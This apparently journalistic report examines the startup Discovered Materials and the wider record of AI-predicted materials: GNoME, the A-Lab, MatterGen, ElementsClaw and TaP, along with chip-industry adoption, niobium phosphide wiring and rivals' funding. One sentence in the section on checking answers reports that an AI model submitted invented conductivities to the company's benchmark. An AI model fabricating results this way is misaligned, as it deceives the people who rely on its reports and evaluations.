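Before announcing the prize, the company let frontier models with internet access work on each problem by themselves for several days. Sridhar told TechCrunch that the models made hardly any progress. At the token rate of the benchmark's eight-hour runs, three days of work would use 270 to 900 million tokens, so the models probably had plenty of time to try different approaches.

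It is hard to learn more from the trials without knowing which models took part, how many times they tried and what they produced. Rediscovering a known theory is a different failure from producing a false one or stopping after an hour. Knowing whether the models lacked ideas or the computing power to test them would also help the company's work on DFT.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom discuss similar gaps in announcements about AI and mathematics. Drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, they list unreported failures, undisclosed costs, unclear human help and the possibility that the answer was already in the literature. They add that nobody compares different models on the same questions. Discovered Materials did report a failure, but it had little reason to hide it, because the failure makes its prize interesting.

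Adamczewski and Bloom ran a better-documented trial. They gave five AI models the same 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with $300 of computing for each problem and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. A very low score on open problems with a fixed budget is therefore normal even in mathematics, where AI has had famous successes, so the company's trials aren't evidence that models will keep failing.

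Repeating the trials with each new model and publishing the results would measure progress better than waiting for submissions. Entrants will mostly send in attempts they think succeeded, and they may have given the model a lot of help.

### Checking an answer

In mathematics, an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of open problems chosen so that a computer program can test any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. A program can check a proposed matrix in a moment by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

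In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture is about when one polynomial transformation can be undone by another, and anyone can check a counterexample with ordinary algebra. Fable 5 also submitted invented conductivities in the company's benchmark, but an invented counterexample would have failed the algebra check immediately.

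No program can check a theory of the cuprates in this way. A computer could confirm that the equations follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions also have to be true of real copper oxides. With enough adjustable quantities, a theorist can fit almost any set of existing measurements. BCS won acceptance partly because it predicted one important ratio with no adjustable quantities. The energy needed to break a pair of electrons at very low temperature had to be 3.53 times kT_c, where k is Boltzmann's constant, and measurements on metals such as aluminium and tin were close to that.

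A cuprate theory could face a similar test. The entrant might predict the critical temperature of a compound that nobody has made, and a laboratory would then try to make it. The attempt could take months, and it could fail for reasons unrelated to the theory.

*The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a project of the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, sorts problems into those that need only reasoning about existing data and theory and those that need a large computer search with a model scientists already trust. It leaves out problems that need new measurements. By this test, DFT is probably the best suited of the five to a machine, because accurate reference values already exist for many molecules. The silicon boundary and the effects of light probably need new experiments. The cuprates are harder to classify. After 40 years of experiments, the decisive evidence may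 already be in the literature, but physicists don't agree on what it is.

Every entry in MICDE's *A public registry of machine-reachable scientific problems* states what form an answer should take and how to verify it. Discovered Materials should do the same for its five problems. For the grain problem, entrants could predict the conductivity of ten films from images of their grains before a laboratory measured them. For the silicon boundary problem, they could predict the number of defects after a given heat treatment. Clear tests would also save the judges time. A language model can write a plausible theory in minutes, and an expert who spent two hours on each of 500 such theories would need about half a working year to read them all.

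No report of a submission or an award had appeared by early December 2026. Entrants had probably had only about a month by then, since Hindustan Times was still covering the offer as news on 8 November. A laboratory would probably need longer than that to test a single prediction.

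## What became of earlier materials found by AI

Discovered Materials' list of about 500 crystals is short by the standards of the field. Since 2023, larger groups have announced hundreds of thousands of materials predicted by AI. Other scientists have checked some of them and usually found fewer new materials than the announcements suggested, but a few predictions have held up well in the laboratory.

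### GNoME's 380,000 stable crystals

In November 2023 Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a system of neural networks that picked promising crystals from a huge pool of computer-generated ones and checked them with density functional theory (DFT). *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* (Khan, 2026) reports that GNoME identified 2.2 million structures and predicted that about 381,000 of them were stable. DeepMind called this a tenfold increase in the number of known stable materials.

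Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. They looked through 250 entries in one GNoME archive and drew ten at random from the 384,870 in the larger database. All ten had structures already known from other compounds, though GNoME's versions were usually less symmetrical. One fluoride in the archive, TbSmF₃₀, contained molecules of fluorine gas, which is very unlikely at ordinary pressure. In the larger database, 41,667 entries (11%) contained radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, so few of them could become practical materials.

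A sample of ten is small but informative. If a quarter of the database had unfamiliar structures, a random sample of ten would have only about a 6% chance of including none of them. However, a compound can be new even if its structure is familiar. Table salt and magnesium oxide, for example, have the same structure but are different materials. The review therefore shows that GNoME's crystals are less surprising than DeepMind implied, but not that they can't exist.

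Laboratories have made some of the materials that AI found earlier. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared GNoME's predictions with a database of known crystals and found seventeen that experimenters had recently produced. This number can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the others and the experimenters may not have been following GNoME's predictions.

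### The A-Lab and the meaning of "new"

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make predicted compounds automatically. Its robots mix and heat powders, and its software analyzes the X-ray patterns of the products and selects what to try next. In 2023 the team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Human help later raised the total to 43.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed all 43 of the A-Lab's claimed compounds in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. About two thirds were probably known compounds with disordered atoms, which the A-Lab had misidentified as the ordered crystals it was trying to make. In other cases, a mixture of known substances fit the X-ray pattern better than the claimed compound did. They praised the robots and the choice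 of recipes but considered the automated X-ray analysis unreliable.

According to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the A-Lab team first replied that "novelty" meant absence from its databases, which were not exhaustive. The team published a formal correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 successes, but the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

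The corrected result is 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. Critics counted zero, but the two counts conflict less than they seem to, because the A-Lab team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. The A-Lab is decent evidence that robots can make many requested powders without help, but it does little to show that AI had found dozens of unknown materials.

### How a known crystal can look new

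Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates crystals to match a requested property. To demonstrate it, the team asked for a material that strongly resists compression, chose the proposed compound TaCr₂O₆, and made a sample. They reported that the sample was disordered but still presented the material as new. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the material belongs to a family of tantalum-chromium oxides that chemists first described in 1971.

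These oxides have the rutile structure, with two metal sites in each repeating block. In a disordered crystal, tantalum and chromium share the sites at random, and crystallographers record the average. With one tantalum atom for every two chromium atoms, each site is one third tantalum. DFT can't place a third of an atom, so the computer needs a larger block in which every site holds one whole atom:

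| | Disordered crystal | Ordered computer model |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the block | 3.0 Å | 9.1 Å |
| Metal sites | 2 | 6 |
| Atoms on those sites | each site one third tantalum and two thirds chromium, on average | 2 tantalum and 4 chromium, in fixed places |
| Formula | Ta₁/₃Cr₂/₃O₂ | TaCr₂O₆ |

The right-hand column looks like a different crystal, with a longer cell and a different formula. There are 15 ways to place two tantalum atoms on six sites and 495 ways to place four on twelve, though symmetry makes many of these arrangements equivalent. One disordered material can therefore appear in a database as many "new" ones.

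At 1,500 K, a plausible temperature for making such an oxide, randomly mixing tantalum and chromium lowers the free energy by up to 0.03 eV per atom. Ordering the two metals doesn't seem to lower the energy enough to outweigh that.

A primitive-cell check would catch the repeated supercells in Discovered Materials' benchmark, but it would not catch this. The ordered model is already in its smallest repeating unit, because tantalum and chromium occupy different sites in it. A chemist can recognise the known structure by writing M for both metals. All six metal sites then become identical, the repeating unit shrinks to a third of its length, and the result is MO₂ in the rutile structure, which is easy to look up. The same substitution turns AlSiCN into MX, where M is aluminium or silicon and X is carbon or nitrogen. Ceramics researchers already make disordered mixtures with that formula.

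Someone still has to decide which elements are similar enough to merge. If a program merged silicon with carbon, it would mistake cubic silicon carbide for diamond. Databases that leave out disordered crystals add to the difficulty. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) argues that ordered versions of the missing crystals are then routinely counted as new, which inflates discovery rates.

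*Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) notes that MatterGen's reference list included the disordered parent and that its software tried to match ordered structures to disordered ones. The software still missed this match. The known compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, whereas MatterGen proposed twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt accepts that nobody had reported that exact composition, but regards it as another composition in a known series. Because it had not been reported, his title goes slightly too far in saying that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset".

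Juelsholt's case against the sample itself is stronger. The original analysis assumed that the atoms did not vibrate at all, which is impossible and distorts the estimate of the composition. When he repeated the fit with more realistic vibrations, tantalum filled 43% of the metal sites instead of 33%, which puts the sample closer to the old compound than to the predicted one. The sample also resisted compression slightly less than the old compound, with a bulk modulus of 169 gigapascals against 181. Juelsholt cautions that his figure for the composition could be wrong, because the instrument's details were missing. He could check the analysis because the MatterGen team had made its data public, but he did not contact the team before publishing, so his paper does not include its answer.

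### How often predicted compounds form

The best recent test of database predictions is *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026), by Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, from the University of Florida. They picked 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, a quick and inexpensive method, and examined the products with X-rays. Much of the databases' data came from conventional DFT, so the study tests computed materials in general rather than AI alone.

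Eight compounds formed, two of them in a different structure from the most stable one predicted. Three of the eight were already in the literature, although the team had tried to screen out known compounds. Only GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si were new by a strict standard. Of the failed targets, ten formed a disordered relative of the predicted crystal and eleven separated into several substances.

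Prein and colleagues had a similar experience when they tried to make 24 oxides selected with their synthesizability score. Eight stuck to their crucibles, so they could not examine them. Of the other 16, seven matched the target. The experiment took three days. Only one of the seven was completely new, apparently a form of Y₂MnFeO₆ that made up about 3% of its sample. An earlier attempt with a score based on composition alone had produced none of its nine targets.

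The table adds two other tests that Di Gianluca and colleagues discuss, by Gautier and colleagues and by Narayan and colleagues.

| Test | Compounds examined | Formed, by the team's count | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
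| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Gautier and colleagues probably did so well because they stayed within one family of compounds that chemists understand and chose targets with a large margin of stability. Their six purest products were at least 0.13 eV per atom more stable than competing phases, about five times the typical margin of the Florida successes. Narayan and colleagues looked for sulfides and selenides in sets of elements with no known three-element compound, and found none.

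In the Florida test, three simple checks would have avoided most of the failed attempts. Eleven targets passed all three, with a low predicted chance of disorder, an energy below that of their competitors in one large database, and no unstable vibrations. Eight of those eleven formed, and none of the other 23 did. The team chose the checks after seeing the results, so the checks would probably work less well on new targets. Still, none of the 14 targets with a predicted chance of disorder above one half formed, which is hard to attribute to luck.

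Discovered Materials already requires dynamic stability, which covers the vibrations. It could add the disorder check with almost no extra effort, because the model needs only a chemical formula. The Florida success rate does not apply to the company's submissions, because melting metals together is very different from growing a film below 400 °C.

### ElementsClaw's superconductors

ElementsClaw, an agent from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and several Chinese universities, has one of the better laboratory records. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes how it combines a language model that reads papers with a model of atoms trained on 125 million structures. The agent first screened about 72,000 known crystals and searched the literature on the 1,524 most promising. People then checked its findings and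 confirmed 158 superconductors, including 66 missing from a standard database, and 385 non-superconductors. The agent trained a classifier on these, then screened 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of GPU time and listed 68,000 likely superconductors.

The team made and confirmed the four it highlights:

| Compound | Where the idea came from | Critical temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | variation on an earlier success | 6.5 K |
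| HfZrRe₄ | structure generated by the model | 5.9 K |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | GNoME entry with a corrected structure | 3.5 K |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | existing database of crystal structures | 2.5 K |

Two more mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium also superconducted, at 5.9 and 5.7 K. A seventh compound, Zr₂VRe₃, formed as predicted but did not properly superconduct, probably because vanadium's magnetism breaks up the electron pairs. Six out of seven is a very good success rate, but it is little guide to the other 68,000 candidates, because the team chose the seven carefully and all contain rhenium. When the researchers tested their temperature model on materials with known answers, only 16% of those with the lowest predicted temperatures were superconductors, compared with 72% of those predicted to work above 15 K.

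Co-author Yu Rong calls these the first superconductors discovered by an AI agent and verified in a laboratory, according to 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性* ("Scholars use AI to predict superconducting materials"). How new they are depends on the standard. Hafnium and zirconium are one of the most similar pairs of elements. If M stands for either one, HfZrRe₄ can be written as MRe₂. The agent had found that HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂ were known superconductors, so a chemist might well have expected a half-and-half mixture to superconduct too. Zr₃ScRe₈ also fits the formula if scandium takes a quarter of the zirconium sites. The X-ray patterns agreed closely with the predicted structures, but ruling out disorder requires fitting a disordered model too and comparing the two.

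None of the compounds is likely to be useful soon. The best has to stay below 6.5 K to superconduct, while some cuprates work above 130 K. Rhenium is also one of the rarest metals. The model predicted more than 9 K for Zr₃ScRe₈, overestimating the temperature by at least a third. Still, the work shows that an agent can pick compounds that a laboratory can make and that mostly have the predicted property. Discovered Materials has not yet shown this for a crystal from its benchmark.

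### A heat conductor, predicted and then measured

The closest precedent for the company's search is tantalum phosphide (TaP), which came from the large survey of heat conductors by Li, Chen and colleagues. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim* reported that partners at the University of Texas at Dallas had made the tetragonal form of TaP and that a laboratory at the University of Illinois had measured its thermal conductivity. The best samples reached 152 W/(m·K), close to the value for silicon.

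The survey's DFT calculation had given 211 in two directions and 109 in the third, an average of 177. The measurement was about 14% lower, which is good agreement for such a sensitive property. The comparison is rough, because the calculation covered only atomic vibrations, and electrons also carry some heat in TaP. The result is still encouraging for screening crystals with machine-learned potentials.

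TaP would still fail the company's benchmark. The survey classes it as metallic, so it can't serve as an insulator between wires. Microsoft also acknowledges that other chemists had made tetragonal TaP before, though nobody had considered it as a heat conductor. The figure is for bulk samples, so it doesn't show how well a thin film would conduct heat.

In searches for crystals that block heat, computers have also found overlooked properties in known substances. *Accelerated Discovery of Crystalline Materials with Record Ultralow Lattice Thermal Conductivity* (2025) started from 153,902 materials, kept only those that experimenters had already observed, and selected two iodides for the laboratory. *Approaching the Limit of Intrinsic Crystalline Thermal Insulation* (2026) measured very low conductivity in CsTlI₄, another compound that chemists had already made. In both cases, the researchers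 already knew the crystals could exist. These results somewhat support the company's loose definition of "new", which includes known compounds that nobody has grown as films.

There are fewer documented examples for chip insulators. The closest are two dielectrics made by Riebesell, Surta and colleagues, who chose them for a high dielectric constant rather than a low one. By early December 2026, no one had publicly reported growing and measuring a film for chips from a new heat-conducting insulator proposed by AI.

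### Commercial use as of December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no well-documented case of a new, AI-discovered inorganic crystal in commercial use at scale. It is too early to treat this as a sign of failure, since Khan writes that a new material can take more than ten years to get from idea to product, and GNoME is only three years old. A GNoME crystal on that schedule might not reach the market until after 2033.

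The answer is less certain for mixtures, because software can help adjust the proportions of known ingredients and the manufacturer may sell the result without announcing how it was found. Khan's commercial example, the Berlin company Dunia Innovations, works on problems of this kind. Dunia reports that it ran more than 2,500 tests of additives for supercapacitors, which store charge for quick release, and that the best formulation stored 45% more charge per volt. This is a test result, not a product in mass use, but a better additive is closer to mass use than an unknown crystal. Discovered Materials' thermal interface materials could likewise reach customers well before any crystal from its benchmark does.

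## From a laboratory sample to chip production and revenue

Discovered Materials' first successful film would probably be a sample about a centimetre across. Chipmakers use silicon wafers 300 millimetres wide, with about 700 times the sample's area, and a large factory processes tens of thousands of them a month. The film would have to be equally thick across every wafer, stick to the layer beneath it, and not damage the parts of the chip already built.

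### What a chipmaker checks

One flaw in the wrong place can ruin a whole chip. If flaws fall at random, the share of good chips is roughly

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. The largest GPU dies cover about 8.6 square centimetres. A film that added one fatal flaw per 100 square centimetres would spoil about 8% of them, and using it in twelve layers would spoil 64%. A laboratory sample of one square centimetre would have a 99% chance of containing no such flaw, so the company could make a film that looked perfect and still be far from a usable process.

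Contaminants can cause problems outside the film. Stray sodium or potassium drifts through insulators, and some metals create electrical defects in silicon. Because wafers share machines, a factory may refuse an element that could contaminate other products. An agent could avoid many of these problems by leaving such elements out of its search.

The factory also has to cut and polish the film. Sung, Lee and colleagues explain in *Recent progress in alternative metals for advanced interconnects* (2026) that plasma hardly etches copper, because copper's compounds don't evaporate easily. Manufacturers therefore cut trenches in the insulator, fill them with copper and polish off the excess. Plasma containing fluorine cuts silicon dioxide well because silicon and fluorine form a gas. Aluminium forms a solid with fluorine, so an insulator such as AlSiCN would need a different plasma, probably one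 based on chlorine. Polishing can hollow out the copper or wear down the insulator, and a very hard film beside soft copper would make the surface more difficult to flatten.

Even films of two elements can be hard to control, and a crystal with four elements can fail in more ways. *CuxAl1-x films as Alternatives to Copper for Advanced Interconnect Metallization* (2024) reports that films of copper-aluminium compounds meant for wiring oxidised at the surface, reacted with the insulator beneath, and separated into different phases when their composition was slightly off.

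Then come the reliability tests. With 0.7 volts between wires 10 nanometres apart, the insulator has to withstand 700,000 volts per centimetre for years, while copper atoms try to work their way into it. Engineers speed up the ageing with heat. The usual estimate of how much faster a part fails in the test is

AF = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the energy barrier of the process that causes the failure, k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are absolute. With an E of 0.7 electronvolts, a part at 125 °C ages about ten times as fast as one at 85 °C, so a test to represent ten years of use takes about a year. With an E of 1 electronvolt, it takes less than five months. Nobody knows E for a new material, so engineers have to measure it first by testing at several temperatures. Higher temperatures and voltages shorten the wait, but they may cause failures that would never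 happen in normal use.

Time on the machine is a bigger concern than the price of the ingredients. A film 100 nanometres thick on a 300 mm wafer weighs about 23 milligrams if its density is similar to that of aluminium nitride. At $100 a gram, that is $2.30 of material on a wafer that may sell for more than $10,000, though most deposition methods waste some material. But if atomic layer deposition takes nearly three hours for such a film, a chamber that holds one wafer can coat only about eight a day. A factory handling 1,000 wafers a day would need almost 120 chambers for a single layer, or reactors that coat many wafers at once.

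### Eleven years for hafnium

The change from silicon dioxide to hafnium-based insulators in transistors is a well-documented example of how long adoption takes. The gate insulator separates a transistor's control electrode from the silicon below. By the early 2000s it was so thin that current leaked through. The leak began with chips made in 2001 and was about 100 times as intense two years later, according to IEEE Spectrum (2007). An insulator with a dielectric constant of 20 can be about five times as thick as silicon dioxide and still control the transistor equally well, which greatly reduces the leak. (Chipmakers wanted a high constant here, whereas Discovered Materials wants a low one for the space between wires.)

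Intel's internal research ran from around 1996 to about 2003, a company vice president told Physics Today for *Semiconductor industry switches to hafnium-based transistors*. Intel (2003) announced in November that it was moving the new transistor from research into development, with products possible as early as 2007. Two of its factories were due to be making the first commercial processors by the end of 2007. The whole process took about eleven years, seven for research and four for development. IBM described its own version as the result of "more than ten years of effort" in BetaNews' *Intel Reinvents the Transistor* (2007).

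The new insulator did not work well with the existing gate electrode, so Intel had to find new metals that had the right electrical properties and could survive high-temperature processing. Its engineers wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the search was "very difficult and full of dead ends". They eventually changed the manufacturing order so that the gate metal went in last. An industry research manager told Physics Today that no single company had all the knowledge needed, and a director at the chip consortium SEMATECH considered atomic layer deposition critical to the result. A new material may therefore have to wait for other new materials and equipment before it can be used in chips.

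There is no widely accepted public figure for the cost of the change, but Intel spent more than $20 billion on all research and development from 2004 to 2007, and even 1% of that would be over $200 million. Discovered Materials estimates "years" and "hundreds of millions" of dollars for the stretch it calls the "valley of death" in 中央社's version of its press release. The cost estimate looks reasonable, and "years" probably means about a decade.

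A heat-spreading film in the upper wiring might take less time, because it would not touch the most sensitive part of the transistor. But chipmakers have less reason to take a risk on a new film. They had few ways left to stop the leak through the gate, whereas they can deal with heat by buying a better cooler, running the chip more slowly or stacking fewer layers.

Ruthenium wiring is a less encouraging precedent. The metal outperforms copper in lines 17 nanometres wide or less and resists electromigration, in which current gradually pushes atoms along a wire until it breaks, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?*. Researchers have also learned to etch it directly. But Imec, a Belgian research centre, was still working on how to stop heat from changing the shape of the lines, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec showcases scalable 16nm Ru interconnects*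 (2025). Ruthenium and its properties were already well known, so almost all the development time has gone into making it work in a factory.

### Ramdas's niobium phosphide

Ramdas has already worked on a promising chip material, a conductor called niobium phosphide. Copper wires conduct worse as they get thinner, because electrons that would travel about 40 nanometres through a large piece of copper keep hitting surfaces and grain boundaries. Niobium phosphide is a topological semimetal, a material whose electronic structure gives it conducting surfaces. If the surfaces have a fixed conductance G_s and the interior has a conductivity σ, a film of thickness d has a resistivity of

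ρ = d / (G_s + σ × d).

When a film's surfaces carry most of the current, halving its thickness raises its total resistance only slightly, much less than it would in copper. Its resistivity therefore falls by nearly half.

Khan, Ramdas and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Surface conduction and reduced electrical resistivity in ultrathin noncrystalline NbP semimetal*, which the journal *Science* published in January 2025. Their thinnest film, at 1.5 nanometres, had a resistivity of about 34 microohm-centimetres, compared with roughly 100 for ordinary metals that thin. They describe this as up to six times lower than in bulk niobium phosphide, but they seem to be comparing it with their own 80-nanometre film, which had a resistivity of about 200. A good niobium phosphide crystal has a resistivity of 60 to 70, about twice that of the thinnest film.

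The figure of 34 also comes from subtracting the contribution of the niobium layer, usually 4 nanometres thick, under each film. With the 1.5-nanometre film, the two layers together had a resistivity of 51. Dividing thickness by resistivity gives 5.5/51, or 0.108, for the pair and 1.5/34, or 0.044, for the niobium phosphide, so the niobium phosphide carried about 41% of the current and the niobium carried the rest. The trend looks sound, because the resistivity of copper films on the same niobium layer rose as the films got thinner. But 51 is the more practical number for a chip designer, who has to fit both layers.

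The films worked without being good crystals, which may be the most useful part of the result. They were disordered, with crystalline patches a few nanometres across. The team sputtered them at 400 °C, about the highest temperature that finished wiring can withstand, whereas earlier materials of this kind usually needed more than 600 °C. Ramdas said in Stanford Engineering's *A new ultrathin conductor for nanoelectronics* that researchers had expected to need single-crystal films, which are "really hard to deposit".

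This advantage doesn't carry over to the company's insulators. Disorder left surface conduction largely intact in the niobium phosphide films that Ramdas studied at Stanford, but it would ruin the long phonon paths that let a crystal conduct heat.

### How far it has got

After the *Science* paper, the Stanford team did not expect niobium phosphide to replace copper throughout a chip. Copper is still better in thicker wires. Xiangjin Wu, a co-author, told Stanford Engineering that materials of this class need to conduct even better before chipmakers adopt them. The group was still turning its films into narrow wires for testing, which matters because wires have side walls and ends and carry much more current for their size than a broad test film. A later conference abstract, *Unconventional reduction in resistivity of atomic scale topological semimetal*, still lists making atomically thin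 films reproducibly as a key challenge.

In one encouraging result on stability, the resistivity of uncapped niobium phosphide films changed by less than 10% over four days in air. Cheon, Kiani and colleagues (2025) found in *Surface-dominant transport in Weyl semimetal NbAs nanowires for next-generation interconnects* that the resistivity of wires made of niobium arsenide, a close relative, roughly doubled after a day in air and then levelled off. These wires, 40 nanometres wide, conducted three to four times as well as the best large crystals. But the team made them by pressing the material into a porous mould for three hours at 700 °C and about 2,000 times atmospheric pressure, which nobody could do on a chip. Three wires failed at current densities of 26, 42 and 79 million amperes per square centimetre, compared with about 100 million for copper.

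IBM has taken another relative, cobalt silicide, closer to manufacture. *Resistivity scaling study of topological CoSi wires for interconnects beyond copper* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes wires as small as 35 square nanometres in cross-section, made on 200 mm wafers using methods suited to a chip factory. In the best-ordered wires, resistivity was about 80% lower than in much larger ones. In less ordered wires, it only approached the value of a good crystal. Calculations in *Framework to identify defect-insensitive electron transport in topological semimetals* (Joyce, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) show why order can matter. In cobalt silicide, some electrons pass defects almost without scattering if the film has one crystal face on top, but not if it has another. The paper notes that experiments have confirmed the favourable trend in only a very small number of these materials.

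The field was active in late 2026, but Sung and colleagues say that large-area growth, control of crystal direction and compatibility with chip wiring are all at "relatively early stages" for topological semimetals.

### The Intel and TSMC roadmaps

The startup's Y Combinator profile, *matforge*, says that the wiring materials Ramdas discovered "have been adopted into the roadmaps of Intel and TSMC". Neither chipmaker appears to have confirmed this publicly. The startup's earlier website, *AI scientists for material discovery*, says only that the work received "widespread publicity", and the August press release also mentions the attention but no roadmap.

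The claim could be true in a weak sense, because chipmakers keep long lists of materials to watch and a conductor published in *Science* is an obvious addition. It is much harder to believe that either company has scheduled niobium phosphide for a product when its discoverers still wanted better conductivity. The industrial partner on the paper was IBM, not Intel or TSMC.

"Discovered" also gives Ramdas rather a lot of the credit. According to the paper's list of contributions, Asir Intisar Khan conceived the idea with Ching-Tzu Chen of IBM, and Khan led the experiments and deposited the films. Ramdas analysed the electrical measurements and helped write the paper. That is a substantial part of a strong piece of research, but it isn't the part that most resembles growing a new film. (Felipe Jornada, who sits on the advisory board for the company's prizes, was also a co-author.)

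### Selling recipes or selling the search

The founders describe two ways to make money. The company could license or sell patents on new materials and on the methods for making them. Sridhar told Fernholz that it would try to patent the use of a material in GPUs, or the process for making chips with it, and that he hoped to have something worth patenting within a year. The company could also sell the harness and tools to chemical and semiconductor companies, which would run their own searches. The founders lean towards selling the tools first and expect to do both eventually.

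Starting with the tools makes sense because a software customer could pay this year, while royalties on a new material could take much longer to arrive. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, so if adoption takes eleven years, nine years of royalties remain. If a chipmaker paid $10 a wafer on 50,000 wafers a month, royalties would total $6 million a year. An investor who wants a 30% annual return would value the first year's $6 million, eleven years away, at only about $335,000 today.

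A patent also has to explain how to make the invention, so a computed crystal with a critically flawed recipe has little licensing value. The company has published its benchmark materials, and in many countries an invention can't be patented if it was published before filing. The company may have filed first, though, and it could still patent a deposition process it develops later.

Selling the tools has a weakness too, because customers can rent the same language models, and even Mohapatra, the Lightspeed partner, expects predicting new materials to become a commodity. The harness will keep its value only if it contains something customers lack, such as good tests of whether a recipe will work. One sceptic asked the founders why a company with "the keys to the kingdom" would sell them instead of finding the materials itself and becoming the sole supplier. The best answer is probably that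 a supplier needs a chemical plant, which a two-person startup can't build.

Others doubted that large firms would need Discovered Materials. IBM researchers, for example, co-wrote the niobium phosphide paper and made the cobalt silicide wires. In Northwestern University's *New materials could keep electrons moving in tiny chips* (2026), the materials scientist James Rondinelli also credits IBM with helping his group choose materials that suit the steps and temperatures of chip manufacture. The founders' closest reply is Sridhar's view that their data and expertise will help them compete with the leading AI laboratories. That is less convincing against IBM, which has both, plus decades of unpublished failed experiments. A smaller chemical supplier without its own AI group seems a more likely first customer.

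The founders agree that the chip industry avoids risk, and say they have seen promising startups get stuck after a few years for this reason. They are willing to look at other markets where customers may be more flexible, such as tiny mechanical devices, light sensors and high-power electronics. They also agree that they will need a partner for testing, because the equipment and procedures soon become very expensive. On the cost of materials, they reply that chipmakers care less about price than other industries do if the performance is good enough, though they concede that this argument doesn't cover the effort of making a material.

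### How much rivals have raised

CuspAI, a startup in Cambridge, England, is the strongest rival. It raised $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*. On the same day it launched a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories, including Samsung, which makes chips, and Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research, which make the machines that deposit and etch films. Discovered Materials will need partners like these. Coalition membership doesn't stop them from working with a smaller company, but they already have a relationship with CuspAI.

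Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, started with $300 million. Orbital Industries raised $50 million in a round led by the venture firm Plural, according to Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026). Apoha, which works on substances from proteins to paints, announced $36 million over two rounds, according to Kahn's *Apoha, a startup building AI models for creating new materials* (2026). Polaron and Altara raised seed rounds close in size to Discovered Materials'. Polaron helps manufacturers improve materials such as battery electrodes, according to Imperial College London's *Materials AI spinout Polaron raises $8 million in seed funding*. Altara, described in Greylock's *Introducing Altara*, sells AI tools to scientific and engineering teams.

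| Company | Amount | Kind of funding | Compared with Discovered Materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | $450 million | Series B | 50 times |
| Periodic Labs | $300 million | seed | 33 times |
| Orbital Industries | $50 million | Series B | 5.6 times |
| Apoha | $36 million | seed and a later round | 4 times |
| Discovered Materials | $9 million | seed | – |
| Polaron | $8 million | seed | 0.9 times |
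| Altara | $7 million | seed | 0.8 times |

A Series B comes later than a seed round and usually follows some evidence of progress, so the first column is not a ranking of how well the companies have done. Discovered Materials also has a narrower goal, since it works on heat in chips while CuspAI looks for many kinds of materials. That focus lets it do more with a small sum, but it doesn't lower the price of a 300 mm test wafer.

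### What $9 million can buy

Ten employees at $250,000 a year each, including benefits and overheads, would cost $5 million over two years. The founders want two deposition tools and two measuring instruments. Research versions typically cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, so the four might cost $1.2 million, and gas lines, exhaust and safety systems perhaps another $800,000. That leaves about $2 million of the $9 million for experiments, computing, rent, patents and any prizes won.

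Experiments would be a small part of this. If each attempt takes ten runs at $300 each, as assumed earlier, two teams that each make one attempt every two weeks would complete 104 attempts in two years for about $312,000. The company could therefore afford to test whether several of its candidates grow as films and conduct heat.

Discovered Materials could not afford to qualify a film for chip production with its $9 million seed round. A single production machine for 300 mm wafers can cost several million dollars, and the film would need to pass through many other machines before anyone could test it inside a chip. A more realistic aim is to make a film, measure its properties and develop a recipe that a second laboratory can repeat. The company could then ask a chipmaker or equipment maker to try the film on full-size wafers, or ask investors for a much larger sum.

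### The investor's case

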